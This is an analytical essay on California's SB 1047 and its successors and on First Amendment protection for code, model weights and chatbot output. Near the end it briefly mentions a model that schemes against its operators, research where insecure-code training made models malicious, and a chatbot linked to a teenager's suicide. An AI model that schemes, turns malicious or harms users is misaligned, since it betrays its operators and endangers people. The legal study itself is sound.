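Prosecutors might still have misused the provision, and Brookings noted a warning that an ambitious one could use it against a company. The certificates would have been easier to challenge than an ordinary statement of fact, because an executive had to swear that the company had complied with duties described in words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate". If a colleague had written an email calling the safeguards inadequate, a prosecutor could argue that the executive knew the statement was false. Even if the charge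 failed, an investigation would be costly for the company and frightening for the person who signed.

The bill's perjury penalty expanded during the spring. In the March text, it applied to the certificate that a developer filed when it judged a model safe before training. The Senate committee suggested making the certification process consistent across the stages of development, and by June the penalty also covered annual certificates. Legislators removed the penalty in August, leaving California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Brookings doubted that the change would make much practical difference.

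### Chilson's claims and the text

Chilson's charge that developers would have to "prove a negative" misstates the June standard. The text defined reasonable assurance as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". A developer that could not give that assurance could still train its model, as long as it took the precautions and no unreasonable risk remained.

In the spring, a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made a related complaint. It said the bill created a catch-22, because a developer had to certify a model's safety before training it but could learn whether it was safe only by training it. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that a developer only had to determine *whether* it could make such a finding. The committee expected most developers to be unable to, and to go ahead with safeguards in place. The Chamber repeated its argument in June,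 and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted it and abolished the exemption for models certified as safe. The senators had read the bill more accurately, since the June text said a developer "may" seek the exemption and there was no penalty for going without it. But the complaint did expose an odd feature of the bill, which invited companies to swear to the properties of a model before it existed.

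The March wording was closer to what Chilson described. The test was whether a developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which is much harder than giving reasonable assurance.

Chilson also wrote that the Division would set the threshold of "computer power or expense" above which the law applied. This was wrong under the text of 5 June, which fixed both numbers and only allowed the Division to publish information to help developers apply them. The Assembly committee's amendments later that month made his claim partly correct. From 2027 the Division, under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models, would set the computing threshold by regulation, but it could not change the $100 million figure.

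The committee said that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million to train and that only a new law could change this, but that was true only of new models. The amendments also covered companies that fine-tuned an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and from 2027 the Division could change that threshold too, with no minimum cost to limit it. At Encode Justice's price of at least $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, the initial threshold meant about $30 million of computing, more than most small firms could afford. The committee thought the threshold might prove far too high, because OpenAI had reported changes in its models' behaviour after fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 examples. If the Division had agreed, it could have lowered the threshold a long way.

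The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings called this a misreading of the definition of a developer. The firm ignored the computing threshold, but it was right that the June amendments had no dollar limit for fine-tuning. Legislators added a $10 million limit in August.

Chilson's most serious claim was that the Division could attach its own conditions to a research project or "block it entirely", and could approve a plan and punish the company for it later. The 5 June text gave the Division neither power. It could review certificates, issue guidance and advise the attorney general about possible violations. Only a court could impose a penalty or, at the attorney general's request, order a company to stop. Chilson seems to have attributed to the Division the kind of authority that the RAAIA gave its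 federal agency.

He missed the provision that came closest to a licence. Under the Assembly committee's amendments, from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model, and the Division would have decided which auditors could issue one. The committee said in the same document that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". That statement is defensible because no official would have ruled on a model, but developers would still have needed advance permission from a state-approved auditor. The final bill required a yearly audit instead of a certificate.

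### Why vague duties might work like a licence

The bill's text supported Chilson's fear of later punishment more than his claim about blocked projects. Under the June version, an exemption was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a "reasonably foreseeable" risk. A risk counted as foreseeable if, by the time the model was released, any other developer of a comparable model had identified it, even if that developer had not published the finding. A company could decide in January that its planned model was safe, release it in December, and face a claim based on a risk a competitor had discovered privately in the autumn. The clause on honest mistakes offered some protection, but only to a company that noticed its error in time to report it.

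The lack of an approval step made this uncertainty worse. A company with a licence can show a court that the government examined its plans and accepted them. Under SB 1047, a company could file every document on time and still not know whether its precautions were reasonable until a judge or jury decided.

Suppose a company trains a model with computing worth $200 million at average cloud prices. For a first violation, the June text allowed a civil penalty of up to 10% of that amount:

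0.10 × $200 million = $20 million

For each later violation the limit was 30%:

0.30 × $200 million = $60 million

Two violations could therefore cost the company $80 million. A court could also award damages to people who had been harmed and order the company to shut the model down. Under the June text, a court could impose a penalty even if a violation had caused no harm, so skipping part of the promised testing might have been enough. Penalties could not apply to violations before 2026.

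A company facing such sums would want to know in advance what the state considered reasonable, and the Frontier Model Division was the obvious place to ask. The Division could issue guidance with more specific requirements, and it read the certificates and advised the attorney general. It also had to draft model jury instructions for cases under the act, which the state's Judicial Council could adopt. The courts would have made the final decision about what "reasonable" meant, so Chilson overstated the Division's influence when he wrote that the Division would determine it. But few companies would want to release a model after the Division had expressed doubts about it, so its informal advice could have come to work like a permit, without the deadlines and appeals that permits normally have.

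CalChamber (2024), the Chamber of Commerce's news service, complained in April that the Division had an "ambiguous and ambitious purview" and that developers would have to report "unsafe behavior" by a model, though the bill never defined "unsafe". By June, the drafters had addressed the second complaint by referring instead to behavior that materially increased the risk of someone using a hazardous capability. The Senate committee conceded in the spring that the language on developers' obligations was "arguably overly vague" and noted how often it mentioned reasonableness.

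Defenders saw the flexible wording as a strength. Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, a newsletter article on the later version of the bill, argued that developers would not have to guarantee safety, only take the care expected of a normal organisation facing risks of at least $500 million in harm. Brookings added that American tort law, under which people sue for injuries, already requires reasonable care from AI developers and has centuries of precedent on what that means. The Assembly committee called the duties "not onerous", since they resembled what leading companies said they already did. But the law firm Orrick (2024), advising clients in July, expected "substantial compliance obligations".

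The comparison with tort law is weaker for the June text because courts normally decide what was reasonable after an accident, when they can examine a particular injury and its cause. Under the June text, they would have had to decide whether precautions were reasonable against a disaster that had not happened, for a technology with few settled practices. Even so, a developer confident in its own judgement could have released its model and defended the decision in court, which the RAAIA's permit system did not allow.

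### From March to August

Legislators made the last large changes in August. The final version, also on FastDemocracy, differed from the March text on most of the disputed points.

| | March 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Exemption for safe models | Yes, after a "positive safety determination" | No |
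| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, or fine-tuning above set limits |
| Ban on training at unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's declaration | Safety determination certified under penalty of perjury | Signed statement without perjury |
| Recipient | Frontier Model Division | Attorney general |
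| Outside audit | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 |
| Basis for penalties of 10% and 30% | Development cost without labour | Cost of training computation |
| Harm needed for those penalties | No | Yes, or an imminent risk |
| Source | Senate Judiciary Committee | FastDemocracy |

Anthropic had asked for the change to enforcement. The final text limited the large penalties to violations that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. It listed injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, as a separate remedy without that condition. Brookings therefore slightly overstated the change when it said that the attorney general could now sue only when critical harm had happened or was imminent. In the example, a company that skipped its tests and harmed nobody would no longer have risked $20 million, but the attorney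 general could still have asked a court to order the tests.

The newsletter From the New World, a critic of the bill, said that legislators had eliminated the Frontier Model Division "in name only" and renamed it the Board of Frontier Models. The board was in fact a separate body, which the Assembly committee had proposed in June to supervise the Division. But other bodies would take over some of the Division's work. The Government Operations Agency would update the computing thresholds and write binding rules for auditors, both subject to the board's approval. It would also issue guidance, which developers now only had to "consider." Developers would send their statements to the attorney general.

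The August changes weakened the argument that SB 1047 was a disguised licence. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* said that under the new standard "no one ever has to 'prove' anything". That fairly described what developers had to do before releasing a model, but in a lawsuit they would still have needed evidence of the care they had taken. The bill also still banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk", and a developer who interpreted that term more leniently than a court did would have broken the law.

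### The veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to a law firm's commentary (Foley, 2024), his concerns were about which models the law covered. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

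Newsom did not call the bill a licensing scheme, and his veto message did not raise the civil-liberties critics' concerns about free speech, surveillance or officials' discretion. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe to act, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. His point about small models would, if anything, justify a law that reached more developers than SB 1047 did. His reasons resembled those of the Chamber of Commerce's coalition, which had told the Senate committee in the spring that the definition of a covered model was both too broad and too narrow. Chilson and Newsom wanted the same outcome, but the veto is not evidence that Newsom accepted the charge of authoritarianism.

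### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener drew on the group's work for SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which passed the Senate 37 to 0. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

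SB 53 kept SB 1047's disclosure requirements. A later Brookings article lists the law's main requirements as standardised safety frameworks, incident reports, internal governance and whistleblower protection, and describes its approach as transparency instead of control. The law kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and can face a penalty for not following it. The law replaced the sworn certificates with a ban on materially false statements about those risks, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

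SB 53 left out SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, along with its yearly outside audit, shutdown requirement and checks on cloud customers. It requires developers to explain their precautions and keep to them, but it does not have a court decide whether a model was safe enough to release. The main reason for comparing SB 1047 to a licence therefore does not apply to SB 53.

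New York's legislature went further at first. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed in June 2025, required developers to publish a safety protocol and report incidents within 72 hours. It also kept SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline, dropped the release ban, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The company with $200 million of training computation would face a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation in either state, compared with $20 million under SB 1047.

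## Whether AI code and model weights are protected speech

Duffield and Chau based their objections on the First Amendment, which protects speech but does not limit the regulation of ordinary products. A court hearing such an objection would first ask whether the developer's activity counts as speech, a question lawyers call coverage. It would then decide how much protection the speech gets. A developer could persuade the court that its model is speech and still lose, because the government can restrict even covered speech if its reasons are strong enough.

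The leading court decisions about software concern encryption programs, a tool for unlocking DVDs, and files for 3D-printed guns. Both sides of the AI debate draw analogies to these decisions.

### The encryption cases

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C that trained people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

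As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and two programs, and later wrote out the programs' steps in English. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish, officials classified Snuffle as a munition and told him he would need a licence to export the paper, the programs or the English instructions. He sued. In 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose rules counted posting a program on the internet as exporting it if foreigners could reach it. The rules exempted printed source code but not the same code on a floppy disk.

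In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, wrote that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government hardly disputed this, but argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without telling the user anything. Fletcher replied that a computer cannot run source code until someone compiles it, and that code can have a practical function and still be expression. Otherwise, she warned, the government could claim power over spoken words as soon as computers could carry out spoken commands. People now give chatbots commands in plain English.

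Fletcher emphasised that the ruling was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and the court gave no opinion on object code because it had no evidence about how people use it to express ideas. Judge Bright, who joined her, added that source code also controls computers and gets no First Amendment protection in that role. The dissenting judge considered encryption source code a building tool.

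The opinion no longer binds any court, though judges may still use its reasoning. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it later in 1999 when it agreed to rehear the case, and then called off the rehearing as moot. When Bernstein cited the opinion in a later round of the lawsuit, government lawyers objected in *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment* that it "no longer exists".

Peter Junger's case produced a ruling that still stands. Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs fell under the export rules. He could send a printed textbook chapter containing such code abroad without a licence, but an electronic copy might need one.

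In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Martin held for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. He compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. His reasoning applied to source code in general, whereas Fletcher had relied on evidence about how cryptographers work.

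But Martin did not decide whether the export rules were valid. Officials had just amended them, so he sent the case back to the trial court. He wrote that courts should consider what code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security could outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that the rules would reduce them.

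### What code expresses and what it does

The federal appeals court in New York took a similar view of code in 2001 but upheld a restriction on it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, film studios sued Eric Corley for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs so people could copy them. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits distributing such tools, and a trial judge had ordered Corley to take the program down.

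The appeals judges agreed with Corley that DeCSS was speech, since a programmer could read it and learn from it. They included object code because experienced programmers can often read that too. They thought it made no difference how few people understood the language, so a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same constitutional status as one written in English.

The judges then considered what the program did. Unlike a recipe, which a cook must read, understand and decide to follow, DeCSS could unlock a film for someone who clicked once and understood none of the code. The judges concluded that the law targeted this ability rather than any ideas the code conveyed. They compared it to a ban on trafficking in skeleton keys for jail cells, which would be just as neutral if some of the keys had slogans on them. The government therefore needed only a moderately strong justification,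 known as intermediate scrutiny, and preventing unauthorised copying was enough.

The same court had earlier considered a program that told people when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers told customers to follow its signals without second-guessing, and the court held that a program sold for that use was not speech. The *Corley* judges drew on this case to distinguish code by its audience. Code is never speech when it instructs a computer, may or may not be speech when it gives signals to its user, and can be speech when one programmer shows it to another. DeCSS qualified as speech on that last basis.

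Opponents of AI licensing often cite these cases together to argue that code is speech, but *Corley* helps supporters of licensing at least as much. The court agreed with Corley that the First Amendment covers code, but held that it did not protect him from an order not to post the program.

### The 3D-printed gun case

The most important recent ruling also concerns files that let people make something dangerous. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes designs for printable guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) reports that the company had settled an earlier dispute before New Jersey acted against it in 2018. In July, the state's attorney general threatened legal action unless the company stopped publishing the files for New Jersey residents. In November, the legislature made it a crime to give digital instructions for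 printing a gun to anyone in the state who was not a registered or licensed manufacturer.

The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued and argued in the trial court that the First Amendment protects all computer code. In February 2026 a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against them. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but held that it does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Anyone claiming protection must show that the law burdens a particular use of the code that communicates ideas.

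Krause rejected Martin's comparison with a musical score. She wrote that playing and composing music are always expressive, whereas code can make a machine do something without expressing anything. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, she noted that robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery, yet nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. She also pointed out that legislators can prohibit distributing viruses and ransomware, even though they are code.

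Under her test, courts look at the technical form of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. The complaint had too little detail on any of these. It listed file types and alleged that every file had technical, artistic and political value. Some of the files were plain text about federal gun laws, which New Jersey had not restricted at all. The company had declined a chance to add details, so the court upheld the dismissal.

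Krause therefore left open whether printable gun designs are speech. She also did not decide whether New Jersey had imposed a prior restraint, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the First Amendment covered the designs.

The two sides describe the decision differently. The title of *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), by the gun-control group Everytown Law, is too broad, since a better complaint might have produced a different result. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the dismissal largely to technicalities and gaps in the record, but omits the new rule that some code falls outside the First Amendment altogether. That rule will bind trial courts in three states whatever happens to the gun files.

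The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", arguing that the appeals courts now disagree. Krause's ruling does conflict with Martin's, because Martin protected source code without asking how anyone was using it. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November 2026, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). By early December, the justices had not decided whether to take the case.

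### Training code and research papers

Free-speech precedents fit some of what an AI developer produces much better than the rest. Research papers have the strongest claim to protection, because a paper about how to train a model is scientific writing for human readers and does not run on a computer. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) want the government to approve AI models before their release, but they accept that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too. They expect classifying such research as secret to be much harder to defend in court than requiring a licence to release models.

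Rules about tools can still affect research papers. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* reports that Edward Felten, a professor who had broken the protection on digital music, faced threats of liability under the law used against Corley if he presented his findings.

The source code used to train and run models is also a good candidate for protection. Mark and Scher point out that engineers write this code, discuss it and learn to write it at university. They caution that a court might see different interests at stake in a company's proprietary code than in the work of Bernstein, an academic who wanted to share it.

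SB 1047's critics applied the argument about code to the whole bill. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* calls it an unconstitutional prior restraint on "the creation of speech – in this case, code". The industry group cites the Supreme Court decisions *Reno v. ACLU* and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* as establishing that programming languages are protected speech. *Reno* struck down limits on indecent material online, and *Brown* struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, but neither was about programming. *Bernstein*, *Junger* and *Corley* would have been more relevant, though none supports so broad a claim. Chamber of Progress also quotes Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute calling the bill "probably illegal", but the quoted passage is about badly targeted requirements and does not mention speech.

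A simpler problem with the charge is that SB 1047's duties applied to developers who trained or released very large models. A company could have published its training code, or a paper explaining it, without certifying anything. None of the RAAIA's four permits was for publishing training code either.

Both bills restricted *running* the code. But running a training program on thousands of chips means giving instructions to machines, a kind of communication the *Corley* judges treated as unprotected. A training permit therefore looks more like a permit to operate a factory than a permit to publish its blueprints. Opponents of licensing have a better argument about the weights that training produces, especially if the developer wants to publish them.

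### Why model weights are the hard case

People write the training code, but the training process sets the model's weights automatically. No engineer picks an individual weight or could say what most of them are for.

*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024), by the law professors Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, concludes that model weights will almost never be any human's expression. They apply the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which requires that someone intended to convey a particular message and that the audience was likely to understand it. They think weights meet neither requirement. As evidence, they note that leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin to understand how a medium-sized model works internally.

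Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion by comparing weights to object code, because both instruct a machine. They say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*, but the court expressed no opinion on it. The court in *Corley* treated object code as speech when programmers could read it. So even if weights resemble object code, that does not settle whether they are speech.

Some facts about weights favour protection. Developers publish them, others download them, and researchers study them to learn how models work. The months of effort that Salib and colleagues mention show that weights are very hard to read, but also that people can learn something from them. If the difficulty of a language made no difference in *Corley*, it is not obvious why the difficulty of reading weights should be decisive.

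The test for a particular message may also be too strict. Martin noted in *Junger* that the Supreme Court regards Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" as unquestionably protected, and it would be hard to name a particular message in either. But Pollock and Carroll made their works themselves, whereas an automatic process sets the details of a model's weights. This lack of an author is a better reason to doubt that weights are speech than how few people can read them.

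A developer might answer that weights are information, and that publishing information is speech even when nobody composed it, as when scientists publish telescope measurements. Defense Distributed tried a version of this argument, calling its files "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves. Weights also do nothing until other software loads them. Krause was unwilling to treat all information as speech. She cited rulings that deny First Amendment protection to navigational charts, which are full of information but serve pilots as a tool, like a compass.

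Under her test, the answer could depend on who publishes the weights and why. Suppose a university laboratory releases a model's weights with a paper on how the model stores facts. It has a serious claim that the release is speech, because it is communicating with other scientists, who will examine the weights as evidence for its findings. A company that releases identical weights so that businesses can run a customer-service chatbot has a much weaker claim, because the businesses will load the file and never look inside it.

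The two releases are equally dangerous, however, because anyone can download the laboratory's file and use it as a chatbot or for something more harmful. A safety law would have little reason to treat them differently. The laboratory might therefore establish that the First Amendment covers its release and still lose, as Corley did, because the law restricted the file based on what it could do.

Under existing case law, a broad claim that all model weights are speech will probably fail. A narrower claim from someone who publishes weights for study has a reasonable chance of persuading a court that the First Amendment applies. The outcome would then depend on the level of scrutiny and on whether requiring a licence to release a model is a prior restraint.

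### Models as tools for expression

Salib and colleagues think the First Amendment limits how governments can regulate AI. They agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government, even though the systems have no rights of their own. They argue that people use general AI models as tools to compose, refine and transmit what they want to say, as well as for tasks that express nothing, such as designing proteins. In their view, the First Amendment protects tools for expression, but less strongly than expression itself.

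The professors applied this theory to SB 1047 in June 2024. They acknowledged that a developer who could not certify a model as safe probably could not take the bill's precautions after releasing the weights openly, so the bill did restrict open release. They still considered it constitutional because preventing mass casualties is an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas. They compared the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it prevents protesters from burning effigies.

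The professors disagreed about whether SB 1047 was good policy, which makes their agreement on the constitutional question more persuasive. They described the strict March standard, so their argument applied at least as well to the milder text of 5 June. They said they would change their minds if, for example, the state had a policy of rejecting every safety certification without reading it. This was unlikely because the Frontier Model Division could not reject certificates.

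Their theory works best for dangers that resemble what DeCSS did. If a model can break into a water company's computers on its own, a law against releasing it targets an action. But SB 1047 also covered models that would make it significantly easier to create a biological weapon, and a chatbot would do that largely by explaining things to someone. The harm would then depend on a person reading the words, understanding them and deciding to act. The court in *Corley* distinguished a recipe from a program because a recipe needs that human understanding.

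Mark and Scher acknowledge a similar objection, that language models "are functional, but their function is expressive". Regulators can restrict a skeleton key regardless of the slogan on it, but the danger of a chatbot may lie in the content of its answers.

Salib and colleagues make a second argument for such cases. The Supreme Court allows restrictions on some kinds of very dangerous speech, including speech that forms part of a crime or assists foreign terrorists, and they think the capabilities in SB 1047 would almost certainly qualify. Earlier rulings on instructions partly support them. Courts have denied protection to instructions for building a bomb and for breaking the tax laws, though one court protected a magazine's description of a dangerous sex act.

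Detailed help with a weapon of mass destruction is much closer to the instructions in the bomb cases. Yet a law that stops the release of a whole model also blocks its harmless answers, which will be nearly all of them. The bomb cases do not show that the government may suppress a library because one of its books is dangerous. Supporters of licensing can reply that a developer cannot remove the dangerous material after releasing the weights. That is a good argument for acting before release, but the law would still restrict a great deal of harmless material.

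### Who speaks when a chatbot answers

Whether a model's outputs are protected speech matters for licensing because an official who blocks a model also blocks everything people would have read from it or written with it. Even if weights are not speech, users could object that denying the license infringed their own rights.

Salib and colleagues deny that a chatbot's answers are the expression of any human being. For example, ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers probably know little about. It can also call Paul the best Beatle when the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree. Salib also defended this view in the law review article *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*.

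Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson took the opposite side in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They agreed that AI programs have no constitutional rights, but argued that restricting outputs can violate the rights of the people who create the programs. They put more weight on the rights of users, who read a model's output and use it to create their own speech.

The argument about readers applies even if the model has no intentions or opinions. Mark and Scher cite Volokh's point that the Supreme Court has applied First Amendment protections even to foreign propagandists and the dead, because listeners benefit from hearing them. They reply that a listener alone is not enough, since the crash of a falling tree does not become speech when someone hears it. But foreign propagandists and dead authors did once intend to say something, so these examples do not fully settle whether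 a machine's output is protected. Mark and Scher find the argument about users as speakers more convincing. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a political leaflet and then hands it out is speaking, even if the wording is not exactly what they had in mind.

A court in Florida considered these arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old boy killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and his mother sued its maker, Character Technologies, and Google. Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. It called the chatbot's words "pure speech" and said the court did not need to look for an intended message. The mother replied that the chatbot had no intentions in the human sense, so the company had to show that someone meant to express something. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit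 analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* sets out both arguments.

Judge Anne Conway let almost all of the claims go ahead in May 2025, the law professor Bambauer reported the next day in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media. Conway replied that it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Verfassungsblog (2025). An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots. Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media. Barrett had suggested there that the First Amendment might not protect a platform's decisions in the same way if an AI system made them instead of a person.

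Conway said that she was "not prepared" to call the outputs speech "at this stage", as quoted in AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, but she did not rule that they are not speech. She also allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech, but, as Reason explained, the company still had to convince her that the output was protected speech before it could rely on that right.

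Free-speech organisations criticised the decision. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that Conway had taken too narrow a view and misused Barrett's opinion. FIRE wanted an appeals court to step in at once because early rulings on a new medium can have lasting effects. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also rejected Conway's reasoning. EFF, a digital-rights group, said that a chatbot's words can reflect its creators' and users' choices. It warned that if the First Amendment did not protect those words, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a similar concern, that a state could require chatbots to recognise only two genders.

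These warnings are persuasive about laws aimed at particular opinions, and Salib and colleagues also think courts should strike down such laws. They are less relevant to a lawsuit over a child's death or a rule against helping people make nerve gas. A court could protect chatbots' political answers and still allow that lawsuit and that rule. Conway's order gave little guidance on how to separate these cases, and the parties settled in January 2026 without an appeals court ruling.

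## Whether a licence to release a model is a prior restraint

American courts distrust prior restraints partly because English printers once needed a government licence for every book, but not all prior restraints are unlawful. Cities require permits for parades, and several states licensed films well into the twentieth century. The software cases leave open whether releasing a model involves some protected expression. If a court accepted that it does, it would still have to decide what kind of restraint a licence was and whether the government had justified it.

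*Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a paper by Mark and Scher, examines how lawsuits could defeat policies that license models or classify AI research as secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published the paper but described its analysis as a starting point. MIRI noted that the subject was outside the expertise of Scher's team and that Mark, a fellow from another organisation, did most of the work.

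The paper calls an outright ban on a particular publication a classic prior restraint. Courts almost always reject such bans. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Nixon administration failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. In 1979, a trial judge did block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

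Mark and Scher think secrecy rules for AI research would lead to prior restraint orders. They call a licence to release a model an administrative prior restraint because publication requires an official's approval. Courts accept some licensing schemes, depending on what the law targets and how the official must decide.

### Content or function

A law is content-based if it singles out speech for its subject or message. It faces strict scrutiny, so the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which is much easier to satisfy. In Mark and Scher's example, a ban on showing cannabis in public service announcements is content-based, while a ban on all televised announcements after 10 p.m. is content-neutral.

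Courts usually apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) to laws that affect expression only incidentally. Such a law is valid if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts no more expression than that interest requires. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card in protest against the Vietnam War, because the government needed the cards to run the draft regardless of their holders' views on the war.

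In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a law that banned the distribution of TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They found the law content-neutral because it was meant to stop China from collecting data about 170 million American users. They upheld it, accepting a reasonable prediction that China might exploit the data rather than requiring proof that it already had.

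That deference would help a government defending an AI licence, since warnings about the worst harms from frontier models are also predictions. But the decision is a limited precedent. The Court relied on the government's concern about data collection, not on its argument that China could secretly manipulate what users saw, which was much closer to content. A sale would also have let TikTok keep showing the same videos, whereas a developer who cannot get a licence for its weights may have no comparable way to publish them.

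Salib and colleagues regard preventing catastrophe as a content-neutral interest because a safety law responds to what a model enables. They note that the Supreme Court has counted access to broadcast television and the prevention of petty crime as substantial interests. They add that such a law "need not be the least speech-restrictive means" of achieving its aim.

Salib and colleagues apply this reasoning even to a test that developers might not know how to pass. Suppose California required red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and a model designed a new bioweapon when the experts asked. The developer might have to shelve the model until safety methods improved. Salib and colleagues would still uphold the rule, unless officials had deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet.

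Mark and Scher make a similar distinction using DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. An American law requiring such refusals would be censorship, whereas a test for whether a model schemes against its operators is aimed at conduct.

The distinction is less clear for language models than this comparison suggests, because regulators test them largely by reading what they write. The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* summarises the opposing position that restrictions on AI use may be unconstitutional because they regulate speech based on its content. Mark and Scher concede that there is a real chance a court would agree, especially about tests for weapons instructions.

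Chamber of Progress quoted an example from the policy writer Dean Ball in which a hacker with poor English writes all the malicious code for an attack on a wastewater plant, then asks a model for a professional-sounding email from the plant's IT director. The same email could appear in a course on spotting fraud. Ball was objecting to SB 1047's perjury penalty, but his example is also relevant to licensing. A developer cannot tell the attacker's request from the teacher's by looking at the text, so a rule requiring developers to block the email would restrict a lot of innocent writing.

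Safety requirements might also change what a model writes about unrelated subjects. Mark and Scher cite research in which training models to write insecure code sometimes made them malicious in conversations unrelated to code. They also cite evidence that safety training can worsen political bias. An unintended effect would not make a law content-based, but it could count against the law when a court considered how much expression it burdened.

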